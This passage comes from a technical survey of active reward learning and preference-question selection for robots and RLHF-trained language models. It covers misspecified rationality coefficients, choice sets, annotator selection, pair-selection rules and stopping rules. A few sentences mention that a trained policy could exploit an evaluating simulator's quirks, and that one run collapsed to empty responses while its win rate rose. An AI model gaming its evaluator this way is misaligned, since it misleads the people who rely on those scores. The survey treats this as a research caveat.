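Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a low $\beta$ when a designer can't estimate it well. They support this with a proof that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the most likely ones whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. The proof has a gap, because if the true reward favours A by 1 and another reward favours A by 2, answering A gives the other reward a higher likelihood than the true one under any positive, finite $\beta$.

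Their experiments support the advice, but every candidate reward in them had the same overall size. When the learner must also infer the size, too low a $\beta$ makes a mild dislike look strong, as in the driver example. A learner can instead treat $\beta$ as unknown and average over its possible values. If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 1 or 5, an answer of A gives odds of 6.3 to 1.

### One coefficient for every kind of feedback

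A single $\beta$ can be too high for clumsy demonstrations and too low for careful comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues found that, even when the true $\beta$ was the same for both, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback only when people were reliable, and comparisons were better when people were very noisy. A noisy demonstrator can choose among many options that reveal little, which a comparison can leave out.

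In one test, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, but the learner assumed 1 for all three. Correcting the coefficients used to choose questions was particularly important, because the learner then asked for comparisons. In another test, the learner assumed 10 when the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and correcting how it interpreted the answers mattered more.

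A study with seven people gave similar results. They steered a marker that kept sliding and moved six times a second, which made demonstrations hard to give. Estimating $\beta$ separately for each kind of feedback improved learning from demonstrations, and helped most when the learner chose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made no clear difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. The participants pursued rewards shown on the screen, so the same coefficients may not hold when people express their own preferences.

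### Mistakes that $\beta$ cannot absorb

Skalse and Abate's result is more reassuring, since they find that a wrong $\beta$ leaves the ranking of policies intact, even if the person's $\beta$ depends on their reward. But the result assumes that the learner knows the person's complete policy and can scale the reward freely, whereas Ghosal's learner had five pieces of feedback and candidate rewards of a fixed size. Scaling the reward also can't correct a $\beta$ shared by demonstrations and comparisons if they each need a different scale.

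Skalse and Abate can guarantee the correct ranking despite a wrong $\beta$, but not despite any other error. The guarantee fails, for example, if the person discounts the future differently from the model or has different beliefs about what actions lead to. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

These are worst-case results, and Ghosal and colleagues tested some of the same errors in simulation. Adjusting $\beta$ reduced regret when people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about the results of their actions. For people who were short-sighted and also paid too much attention to extreme rewards, regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with the estimated $\beta$ and 0.05 with the correct model (random behaviour has a regret of 1). The best $\beta$ for an optimistic person varied a lot with the reward, so a $\beta$ calibrated on one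 reward was poorly suited to another.

Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models of behaviour guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward when a person behaves almost as the model predicts. For example, someone with $\beta=1$ who prefers A by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time. If habit lowered that to 49.75%, the learner would infer the opposite preference. Their distance measure ignores the size of rewards, so it counts this error as a complete reversal, although acting on the inferred preference would lose only 0.01 in reward per choice.

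Villin and colleagues bound the effect of a mistaken person on regret. They assume that the person acts as if optimal for a slightly wrong reward, the same one in every environment. If $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$ is the most that the person's own behaviour loses in any environment on the menu, the learner's regret in environment $P$ is at most a constant times

$$g_k(P)\,\beta_k^2+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}.$$

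Here $\beta_k^2$ measures the remaining statistical uncertainty and is unrelated to the rationality coefficient. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second, so the learned reward is only guaranteed to do about as well as the person.

Choosing environments actively does not multiply this error, but the result covers only tiny errors in the assumed noise coefficient. With the experiments' settings and a reward of length 1 that the menu can fully reveal, the relative error in the coefficient must be below about 0.0005%. The result also doesn't cover a person whose mistakes vary from one environment to another.

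### Options the person never considered

The robot can be wrong about the choice set, meaning the options the person had, as well as about the noise in the person's choices. Freedman and colleagues classify choice-set errors by how the robot's list of options differs from the person's and by whether the best option across both lists was available to the person. They simulated 24 cases of each type in four grids. The regret below is relative to a robot that knows the person's real options, so it can be negative.

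| Robot's list | Best option available to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour much. The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the two lists turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average if both directions are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either list. But the errors don't cancel for a designer who always leaves options out.

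The errors in the last row can make the robot learn the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose the shopper in the peanut example sees packets at \$6 and \$7 and buys the cheaper one. The robot initially considers it equally likely that the shopper likes low prices (the reward is minus the price) or high prices (the reward is the price), and it uses $\beta=1$. With the correct list of packets, the purchase raises the probability that the shopper likes low prices to 73%. If the robot thinks the choice was between \$3, \$4 and \$6, the probability falls to 4%, because the shopper seems to have picked the most expensive packet.

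Freedman and colleagues suggest making the list too long rather than too short. Adding the \$7 packet to the robot's list raises the probability from 4% to 12%, which is better but still badly wrong. The robot also needs to know that the shopper never saw the cheaper packets. Comparisons reduce this problem because the robot shows the person both options, although the person may still overlook part of a clip.

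Sometimes the person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list. This proves that the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe policy.

### Answers that repeat the same evidence

People remember their earlier answers, and someone who misunderstands one question may misunderstand the next in the same way. The product rule can then count the same evidence more than once, as it can with the sticking "off" button. The method that Ghosal and colleagues use to fit $\beta$ has the same weakness.

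Suppose the learner asks the opening comparison five times and the person answers A each time. With $\beta=1$, the odds are $e^5$, or 148 to 1, if each answer is an independent judgement. If the person only repeats their first answer, the odds should stay at 2.7 to 1. Treating the repeated answers as independent has the same effect as overestimating $\beta$ by a factor of five.

Dependence can also be partial. If the person repeats the last answer half the time and judges afresh otherwise, a second answer of A multiplies the odds by only 1.36. A learner can include this in the likelihood if it can estimate how often people repeat themselves. Otherwise, it can leave time between similar questions or count a group of related answers as one. Active learners need to account for dependence because they often ask several similar questions in a row.

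### Rewards that the learner cannot represent

The true reward may not be on the learner's list of candidates, perhaps because the designer left out a feature. More answers can then make the learner confident in a wrong reward, as happened when Mindermann and colleagues' learner assumed that features did not interact. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain that choosing the data actively can make such errors worse because the learner uses its wrong model both to choose the data and to interpret them.

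They study prediction rather than reward learning. If $f^*$ is the truth, $\bar f$ the best approximation that the model allows and $\hat f$ what the learner has learned, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb E[(\bar f-f^*)^2]+\mathbb E[(\hat f-\bar f)^2]+2\,\mathbb E[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)].$$

The first term comes from the limits of the model, and more data can't reduce it. The second comes from learning the wrong version of the model. The last term is positive when these two errors tend to point in the same direction.

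One of their tests fits a straight line to the curve $1+2x-0.5x^2$. Suppose $x$ runs from 0 to 4 and future cases are spread evenly over this range. A learner that maximizes information gain measures at the two ends, because measurements there give the most precise estimate of a line. The curve equals 1 at both ends, so the learner predicts 1 everywhere, although the curve rises to 3 in the middle. Its average squared error is 2.13, compared with 0.36 for the best line. All of the extra error is in the second term.

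The same can happen with comparisons. Suppose a learner assumes that a passenger's comfort steadily rises or falls with merging speed, when it peaks at 25 mph. The learner keeps comparing 20 with 30 mph, because the two speeds furthest apart should be the easiest to judge between. The passenger likes both equally and answers at random, so the learner concludes that speed hardly matters. If it compared 25 mph with 20 and with 30 mph, the passenger would tend to choose 25 both times, which would contradict the assumption.

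Tang and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying information gain by a factor that favours data resembling future cases:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q)\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(h\cup\{q\},D)}{\mathrm{MMD}(h,D)}\right).$$

MMD measures how much the chosen questions $h$ differ from the future cases $D$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on this difference. Their full method also favours points where the current prediction is far from a second model's, since data there may offset the model's error. It had the lowest error in all three of their tests with wrong models. In two of these tests, its data resembled future cases less than the other methods' data did, so resemblance alone doesn't explain the improvement. The method has settings that need tuning.

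For reward learning, a simpler precaution is to draw some questions at random from the situations the system will face. These questions are less informative if the model is right, but they can reveal that it is wrong. They are especially important with Villin and colleagues' active rule. The rule favors environments where the person is close to indifferent, and habit or inattention is likely to influence choices most there.

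### Choosing whom to ask

When several people can answer, the learner can give each person a separate coefficient $\beta_j$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of learning from human preferences, points out that the value of a question then depends on who answers it, so the learner should choose the question and the person together.

The most reliable person isn't always the best choice for learning the reward. If two options differ by $d$, and a person with reliability $\beta_j$ picks the better one with probability $p$, the answer provides $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)$ units of statistical (Fisher) information about $d$. When $d=0.2$, a person with $\beta_j=5$ provides 20 times as much information as one with $\beta_j=1$. When $d=2$, the more reliable person almost always gives the same answer, so the less reliable person provides over 90 times as much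 information. But if the goal is only to find out which option is better, the learner should ask the more reliable person.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) notes that earlier work on active reward learning selected which question to ask but not whom to ask. In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), a simulated learner recommended conferences and could ask several teachers for help. It earned more reward when it chose the teacher than when it was given one at random, in which case it tried all the options about equally often and usually failed to identify the best.

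The learner first has to find out who is reliable. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021), which covers learning to classify, warns that early wrong answers can distort estimates of people's reliability and lead to poor choices later. Some methods therefore try out different people first and then favour those who seem best.

People can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 70 people always prefer A and 30 always prefer B. A learner that assumes they all share one reward may infer that everyone mildly prefers A but answers noisily. If it rates people as reliable when they agree with the majority, it will stop asking the 30 people whose preferences it has most wrong.

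Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes random variation in their answers from stable differences between people. If everyone chose A with probability 0.7 each time, a person's two answers would match 58% of the time. If people had stable but different preferences, the two answers would nearly always match. In that case, the learner needs a separate reward for each person or group. The designer or the people affected have to decide how to weigh these rewards against each other, and more comparisons won't settle that.

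### Testing the model of the person

Repeating questions also tests reliability, provided enough time passes for people to forget their earlier answers. If a person's answers match 58% of the time, they pick their preferred option about 70% of the time. The 70% rate gives $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in reward, but not $\beta$ alone. Repetition doesn't detect a bias that affects both answers in the same way.

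Calibration questions can measure $\beta$ because the designer knows the reward. If the options' rewards differ by 1 and a person answers 22 of 30 questions correctly, the best estimate of $\beta$ is 1.0. But the 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 1.8, so the learner should keep this uncertainty instead of treating 1.0 as exact. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving someone a reward to pursue may be difficult outside an experiment.

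Predictive tests use the person's own preferences. Before asking each question, the learner records the probability it assigns to each answer, then checks its predictions. Questions chosen for their information are poor individual tests, because the learner often assigns both answers about the same probability, so neither would be surprising. The test should therefore include questions where the learner assigns one answer a high probability. If it assigns 95% to one answer on each of ten questions, the chance that three or more of its predictions are wrong is only about 1%.

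The pattern of wrong predictions can help identify the cause. If the learner mainly mispredicts demonstrations, it may have the wrong $\beta$ or choice set for them. If the errors occur mainly on east-facing roads in the morning, the reward may lack a feature for low sun. If one person's answers are consistent but the learner keeps mispredicting them, that person may have different preferences from the others.

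## Choosing preference questions for language models

The robots and simulated cars in the earlier comparison experiments had a few reward weights to learn, and ten or twenty well-chosen answers were often enough. Developers of language models also learn from comparisons, but they collect tens of thousands of them. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

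1. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person or another AI model picks the better one.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They assume that people choose between two responses with Boltzmann noise and $\beta=1$, which is known as the Bradley-Terry model.
3. They train the language model, which is now the policy $\pi$, to maximise

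$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets its size.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model to make the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Each comparison is therefore both evidence about what people want and a training example, and a pair that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other.

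### What changes at this scale

When a reward model has only a few weights, the learner can keep a posterior over them. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) points out that computing or sampling from the exact posterior is intractable for nearly all reward models the size of a language model. The learner also can't list every possible response, so it samples some candidates and chooses a pair from those. With 16 candidates, it has 120 possible questions per prompt.

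Labels arrive in batches, often of 32 or 64, and the learner can't update until all the answers in a batch are in. If it scores each question separately, it may fill a batch with nearly identical questions about the same uncertainty.

The learner can choose prompts as well as response pairs, although most developers draw prompts at random. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) constructs a case in which random prompts leave the trained policy worse than the best one by a constant amount. Real prompt collections may cause less trouble, but a similar problem could arise if a few questions about drug doses were mixed in with thousands of requests for recipes.

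### Uncertainty without a posterior

The most common substitute for a posterior is an ensemble. The developers train several small reward networks from different random starting weights, each taking the language model's internal representation of a response as input. The networks' predictions should converge where the labels determine the reward and continue to differ elsewhere. An epistemic neural network generalizes this approach by taking an extra input $z$, which selects one of many possible reward functions.

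*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an ensemble of ten networks and pulled each towards its own starting weights to keep them diverse. A single network predicted individual choices about as well as the ensemble. The ensemble was much better at predicting pairs of choices jointly, which requires estimating which errors tend to occur together. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used 100 networks and gave each a fixed random component that training never changes. This added less than 5% to the reward model's parameters.

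These networks all take the same internal representation as input. If that representation leaves out a distinction that people care about, the networks can't disagree about it, and the ensemble will show little uncertainty.

Another approach treats the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in that representation and applies classical experimental design. The learner picks the comparisons that maximise the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. The determinant suits batches because a second copy of a question adds less to it than the first. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) tests methods of this kind, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that these methods often rely on local approximations whose quality researchers have not fully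 studied.

The simplest methods use the language model's own probabilities. *CoAct* (2026) compares its method with several of these, including one that selects the prompts with the most unpredictable responses, as measured by entropy. This measure has the same weakness as the action entropy that sent a robot to the broken lift. Responses to a request for a poem have high entropy because many poems would do, even if the learner knows exactly what makes a poem good.

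### Which two responses to show

Suppose an ensemble of four networks, all equally credible, scores four responses to one prompt.

| Response | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| D | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The networks disagree about whether A or B is best, but they all rank both above C and D.

The rule that Dwaracherla and colleagues call infomax chooses the pair with the largest variance

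$$\mathrm{Var}_z\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x,z)\big],$$

where $p(y\succ y'\mid x,z)$ is the probability, according to network $z$, that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. For C and D this probability is 95% under two networks and 5% under the others. For A and B it is 73% or 27%. Infomax therefore asks about C and D, although the system should use neither.

Thompson sampling draws one reward function from the posterior and acts as if it were true. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes an early version for language models that draws one member of an ensemble for each prompt and uses it to write both responses. Double Thompson sampling draws a network and takes the response that network ranks highest, then keeps drawing networks until one ranks a different response highest. In the example, it always compares A with B.

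A newer type of rule is designed to find pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the response that one sampled network scores highest with the response that another scores lowest, such as A with C. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, using an upper bound for one response and a lower bound for the other.

| Pair | Variance of the choice probability | Value of information | Rule that picks such a pair |
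|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.23 | Double Thompson sampling |
| C and D | 0.20 | 0 | Infomax |
| A and C | 0.01 | 0.04 | Double reversed Thompson sampling, DeltaUCB |

The value of information here assumes that the system must pick one of these four responses. Double Thompson sampling comes closest to maximising this value because it compares responses that might each be best. But it ignores how much better one might be than the other, so it would compare A with B just as often if their scores differed by only 0.01, as with the gravel path.

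Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the rules with Gemini Nano, a small language model, on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choices. Each rule chose from 100 candidate responses. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, perhaps because it kept refining its estimates of poor responses. Random pairs needed 30,000 labels to reach a level of performance that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. The researchers used the learned reward to pick the best of 100 responses, a task much like the one in the example, and never trained a policy.

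### Ten times fewer labels

Asghari and colleagues trained the policy, a version of Gemma with nine billion parameters, on 200,000 prompts from an internal collection that covered writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the learner selected the pair with the highest variance in choice probability, which is the infomax rule. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the choice between the two.

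One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The rule therefore avoids asking people to choose between two versions of the same answer.

This method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. But offline RLHF collects every comparison from the original model before training starts, while the new method updates the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore reflects both these updates and the choice of pairs. Online RLHF is a fairer baseline because it makes the same kind of updates but picks two of the 16 responses at random for comparison. Asghari and colleagues report that choosing pairs gave a large further gain over that baseline.

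They also predict a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data. The simulator that supplied the labels was also used to evaluate the final policy, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's quirks would have scored well.

The infomax rule may do less harm here than it did in 2024. As the policy improves, it should produce fewer responses like C and D, so the learner has fewer chances to ask about them. Asghari and colleagues did not compare the rule with double Thompson sampling, so their results don't show which is better when the policy changes during training.

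### When clear differences make better training data

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) directly compared rules for choosing which pair of responses to label. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had 30 open-weight models answer each one. Each rule then chose one pair of responses per prompt. All labels came from a large language model, which judged the responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions.

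Melikidze and colleagues used each set of pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. Both started from Tulu 3, a model with eight billion parameters. The table shows the improvement over that starting point, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy score averages four benchmarks, and the reward score comes from RewardBench 2.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
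| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A small and a large Qwen model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, infomax produced a reward model as good as random choice did but a worse policy, and double Thompson sampling produced a worse reward model and a worse policy than random choice. With double reversed Thompson sampling or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced a better policy than 60,000 labels collected by random choice.

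They attribute this to double Thompson sampling finding strong responses and then comparing them with each other. When DPO trains on A and B, it lowers the probability of one good response in favour of another that is barely better. Training on A and C gives it a clear example to follow and a clear one to avoid. This explanation would reconcile the result with Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, where all that mattered was distinguishing the best response from the next best. It doesn't fully explain the weaker reward model, which may have been trained on too few bad responses to rank them well.

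The rules that did best don't seem to have succeeded by resolving uncertainty. In the example, the networks on average already give A a 90% chance of beating C, so the answer reveals little. The method in the last row of the table also suggests this. It pairs responses from Qwen models with 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It needs no labels or uncertainty estimates, yet it produced the best policy under DPO. It did much worse at training a reward model, and its advantage disappeared with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did far better with those methods than with DPO, but only when the dataset was large. The ranking of the rules therefore depends partly on the use of DPO.

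The rules save labels rather than computing. Melikidze and colleagues generated and judged all 30 responses to every prompt in advance to compare the rules. A developer paying for human labels would need judgements on only two responses per prompt, but would still have to generate the candidates.

### A null result

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. The researchers trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples per setting, drawn from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from UltraFeedback. They used three reward models and several versions of GPT-5 as judges, one at a time. The active method chose prompts where the policy's responses had high entropy, then chose the pairs of responses whose rewards differed most according to the policy itself.

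With GPT-5-mini as the judge on the harmlessness data, random choice did better than the active method for all three models tested. The policy trained on random pairs beat the original Qwen3 model 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the policy trained with the active method. With other judges, the differences were mostly small. The active method also took 181 seconds for each round of selection and training, while random choice took 9 seconds.

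Active selection did help in some runs where training was prone to collapse. With Gemma-2B and a safety-focused judge, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under random choice and hardly changed under active selection. Active selection also had a higher average win rate, 76% compared with 55%. But these averages come from three runs with very different results, so they are weak evidence for either method.

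Win rates were misleading when training collapsed. In a Gemma run with the same judge, the policy's responses became shorter until all 16 in a sample were empty, while the win rate rose above 70%.

This experiment doesn't rule out the other methods. Its active rule used response entropy instead of an ensemble. The rule favored large differences, similar to the rules that worked for Melikidze and colleagues, but all the candidates came from one model and probably varied less in quality than responses from 30 models. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy already supplies informative pairs, so a random choice is good enough. They tested models of at most seven billion parameters and leave open whether the same holds for much larger ones.

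### Better reward models without better policies

Many methods aim to improve the reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy can be a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose a reward model orders 99 of 100 responses correctly but puts the worst one at the top. It gets 98% of the pairs right, yet a system that picks the top-ranked response always gives the worst one. Another reward model might identify the best response and order the rest at random. It gets only about 51% of the pairs right, but the same system would always give the best response.

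*RewardBench 2* (2025) shows that a reward model's benchmark score can be only weakly related to the performance of the policy trained with it. Among eight reward models built from strong versions of the model that the researchers were training, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models.

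The choice of test also affects how well a reward model's score predicts the performance of a policy trained with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, had no significant relation to the policies' performance, while accuracy on another, CARE, explained over 60% of the variation. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts predicted the policy's performance only weakly. A score based on checking both the verdicts and the reasons predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.95 on one benchmark.

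These studies compared finished reward models and did not test how to choose labels. Still, given their results, we can't assume that a selection rule improves the policy just because it improves accuracy.

### General uncertainty or the decision

Infomax, Fisher information and response entropy all measure general uncertainty. Some theoretical work connects this uncertainty to the decision indirectly. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) queries the most uncertain pair and bounds how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one. The proof works because a learner that is certain enough about everything must choose well, but it doesn't show that the learner needed all those labels.

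Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, come closer by separating uncertainty about the size of a difference from doubt about which response is better. If a reward difference lies somewhere between 1 and 5, the learner doesn't know its size but does know which response wins. If it lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the range is narrower but the winner is unknown. Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest

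$$D(y,y')-\big|\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big|,$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $D$ is half the width of the confidence interval for the difference. This score is 0.5 for the narrow range and −1 for the wide one.

They prove that their rule can need far fewer labels. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a small difference $\varepsilon$ and the rest with a difference of 1. To rank every pair correctly, a rule that always reduces the greatest uncertainty needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

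However, this rule uses its labels on near-ties, where a mistake matters least. It would also settle the order of C and D. Zhao and Jun want this, and they criticise measuring a reward model by the loss from its chosen response because this measure ignores the order of the other responses. Their objection applies if the policy will learn from the whole ranking, but not if the system only has to pick the best response. They leave open how the quality of the reward model affects the final language model.

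None of these studies measures decision-relevant ambiguity, which would require a stated set of prompts and the loss from choosing wrongly on each. A learner with an ensemble could approximate it by scoring each prompt by the lowest average regret that one response can achieve across the networks, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do for environments. The score is 0.5 in the example, where the networks disagree about A and B, and would be zero if they disagreed only about C and D. The learner could weight each score by how often users send that kind of prompt and ask first about the prompts with the highest weighted scores. The score would cover only the sampled responses and would miss any mistake that all the networks share. It also treats the decision as a choice from a list, whereas training on one comparison can change a language model's responses to many other prompts. Measuring that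 effect exactly would require retraining the model for every possible answer to every question.

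## Deciding when to stop and testing what was learned

A learner that can rank its questions still needs a rule for when to stop asking. Some designers set a budget. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of treatment outcomes, and the number of comparisons depends on how much time they have. A budget limits the effort but doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the learner may run out of questions before it has settled an important decision. It may also keep asking long after the answers have stopped being useful.

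Three other rules tie stopping to the decision. The learner can stop when no remaining question is worth asking, when the worst-case regret over the feasible set falls below a tolerance, or when its policy is probably close enough to the best one.

### When no question is worth its cost

An exact answer about the grass in the garden example is worth 0.6. If the robot values the owner's time to answer at 0.7, it stops asking and takes the pavement, although it has a 30% chance of losing 2. This rule therefore doesn't guarantee low regret. Stopping shows only that the time needed for another question is worth more than the question would gain on average, given the learner's prior, its model of how people answer and the value it places on their time.

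A one-step version of the rule can stop too soon, as it did when one noisy answer about the grass was worth nothing but two were worth 0.272. No series of answers can be worth more than knowing the reward exactly, so the learner can safely stop if exact knowledge would add less value than asking any single question would take away. Otherwise, it should score longer series of questions before stopping.

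### When the worst case is tolerable

Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for a given use. If it is too large, they advise collecting more feedback, or accepting a weaker guarantee when no more is available. This rule needs no prior and covers every reward in the feasible set, but the true reward must be in that set. That requires the right features, and answers that are correct or wrong by at most a known amount. For example, the learner can keep every reward under which a demonstration lost at most $t$.

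In a worked example, a learner estimates how much Alice prefers always steering right along a road to always steering left. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the difference in value could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner's best estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward consistent with the demonstration and comparisons could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

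If the learner only has to choose between the two policies, it can steer right and lose at most 0.62. With a tolerance of 0.7, it could therefore stop, though not if it had to measure the preference.

### When the policy is probably good enough

The third rule uses the PAC target that Bajgar and colleagues set for PAC-EIG. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a test that a robot can run after each demonstration. The robot samples rewards from its posterior, works out how much its policy would lose under each, and stops when

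$$P\big(\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)\le\varepsilon\mid h\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

This is the same as requiring the value at risk to be at most $\varepsilon$. Brown and colleagues apply a stricter version in ActiveVaR, which stops only when the value at risk is below $\varepsilon$ from every starting state. Both versions depend on the prior and the assumed $\beta$. Under either one, the loss can still exceed $\varepsilon$ with probability up to $\delta$, and there is no limit on how large it can be.

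A designer may find it hard to set $\varepsilon$ in units of reward. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the value of the best policy, but adding a constant to every reward changes this percentage. Trinh and colleagues divide by the gap between the best policy and a random one, so the constant cancels. Their measure can make a poor policy look close to optimal when random behaviour is disastrous. In a driving task, if the best policy is worth 10 and a random one is worth −990, a policy worth 0 has a regret of only 1%.

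The robot also needs enough samples to bound the value at risk. With 100 independent samples and $\delta=0.05$, the simple estimate is the 95th smallest loss, but to be 95% confident of not underestimating the value at risk, the robot has to use the 99th. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest loss doesn't give that confidence. The usual sampling methods produce correlated samples, so the robot needs more samples when it uses them. It also needs a margin for repeated checks, because each check is another chance to pass by luck.

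In small simulated grids, the bounds came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and were at least as high as the true regret in almost every case. Trinh and colleagues also tested two simpler rules, which stop when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations or when it matches demonstrations held back for checking. Both rules could stop too early for a car that has seen only ordinary mornings. Its policy would stay the same and match every held-back morning, even though it had learned almost nothing about the school street.

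The three rules can give different results for the same evidence. The table shows their results for the grass, with a cost of 0.3 per question, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.1$.

| Situation | One-step value | Worst-case regret | Probably good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers yet, exact answers available | ask | ask | ask |
| No answers yet, answers 80% reliable | stop | ask | ask |
| One unfavourable answer, 80% reliable | stop | ask | stop |
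| One favourable answer, 80% reliable | ask | ask | ask |

When answers are unreliable, the feasible set never shrinks, so the worst-case rule never stops. The probability rule stops after one unfavourable answer, when the chance that the grass is worth +2 has fallen to 9.7%.

Zhao and Jun's measure of doubt also suggests stopping when the learner is confident about the winner of every comparison. This rule would establish a complete ranking, but the learner would never stop if two options were exactly equal.

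### When the task changes

Suppose the owner has said for certain that the grass is worth −4. The robot takes the pavement, its regret is zero, and it stops asking questions under all three rules. Then builders close both the pavement and the grass, so the robot must either cross the pond or stay at home, which is worth −30.

The pond is worth −37.5 on average, so the robot stays at home if it doesn't ask. If it learns the exact value first, it crosses when the pond is worth −10 or −20, gaining 20 or 10 over staying. Each case has a probability of one quarter, so the question about the pond is now worth 7.5, up from 0. The minimax regret has risen from 0 to 20, and the probability that the robot's choice is within 1 of the best has fallen from 100% to 50%.

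The robot's beliefs about the pond are the same as before, but they now matter to its decision. A series of questions is complete only for the decisions the learner was considering, so the designer should record those decisions with the result and repeat the stopping test whenever they change. The test requires new planning but no new answers. It can also lead to a simpler question. Here the owner only has to say whether crossing is worse than staying at home, and that answer has the full value of 7.5.

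### Asking now for later tasks

The robot could have asked about the pond before the builders arrived. Suppose asking reduces the reward by 1 and the closure has a probability of 50%. Asking in advance has a net value of $0.5\times7.5-1=2.75$. Waiting until the closure happens is worth $0.5\times(7.5-1)=3.25$, because the robot then asks only if it needs the answer. But if the owner can be reached on only half of the days when the closure happens, waiting is worth just 1.63. Broad questioning in advance therefore makes most sense when the person will be hard to reach later.

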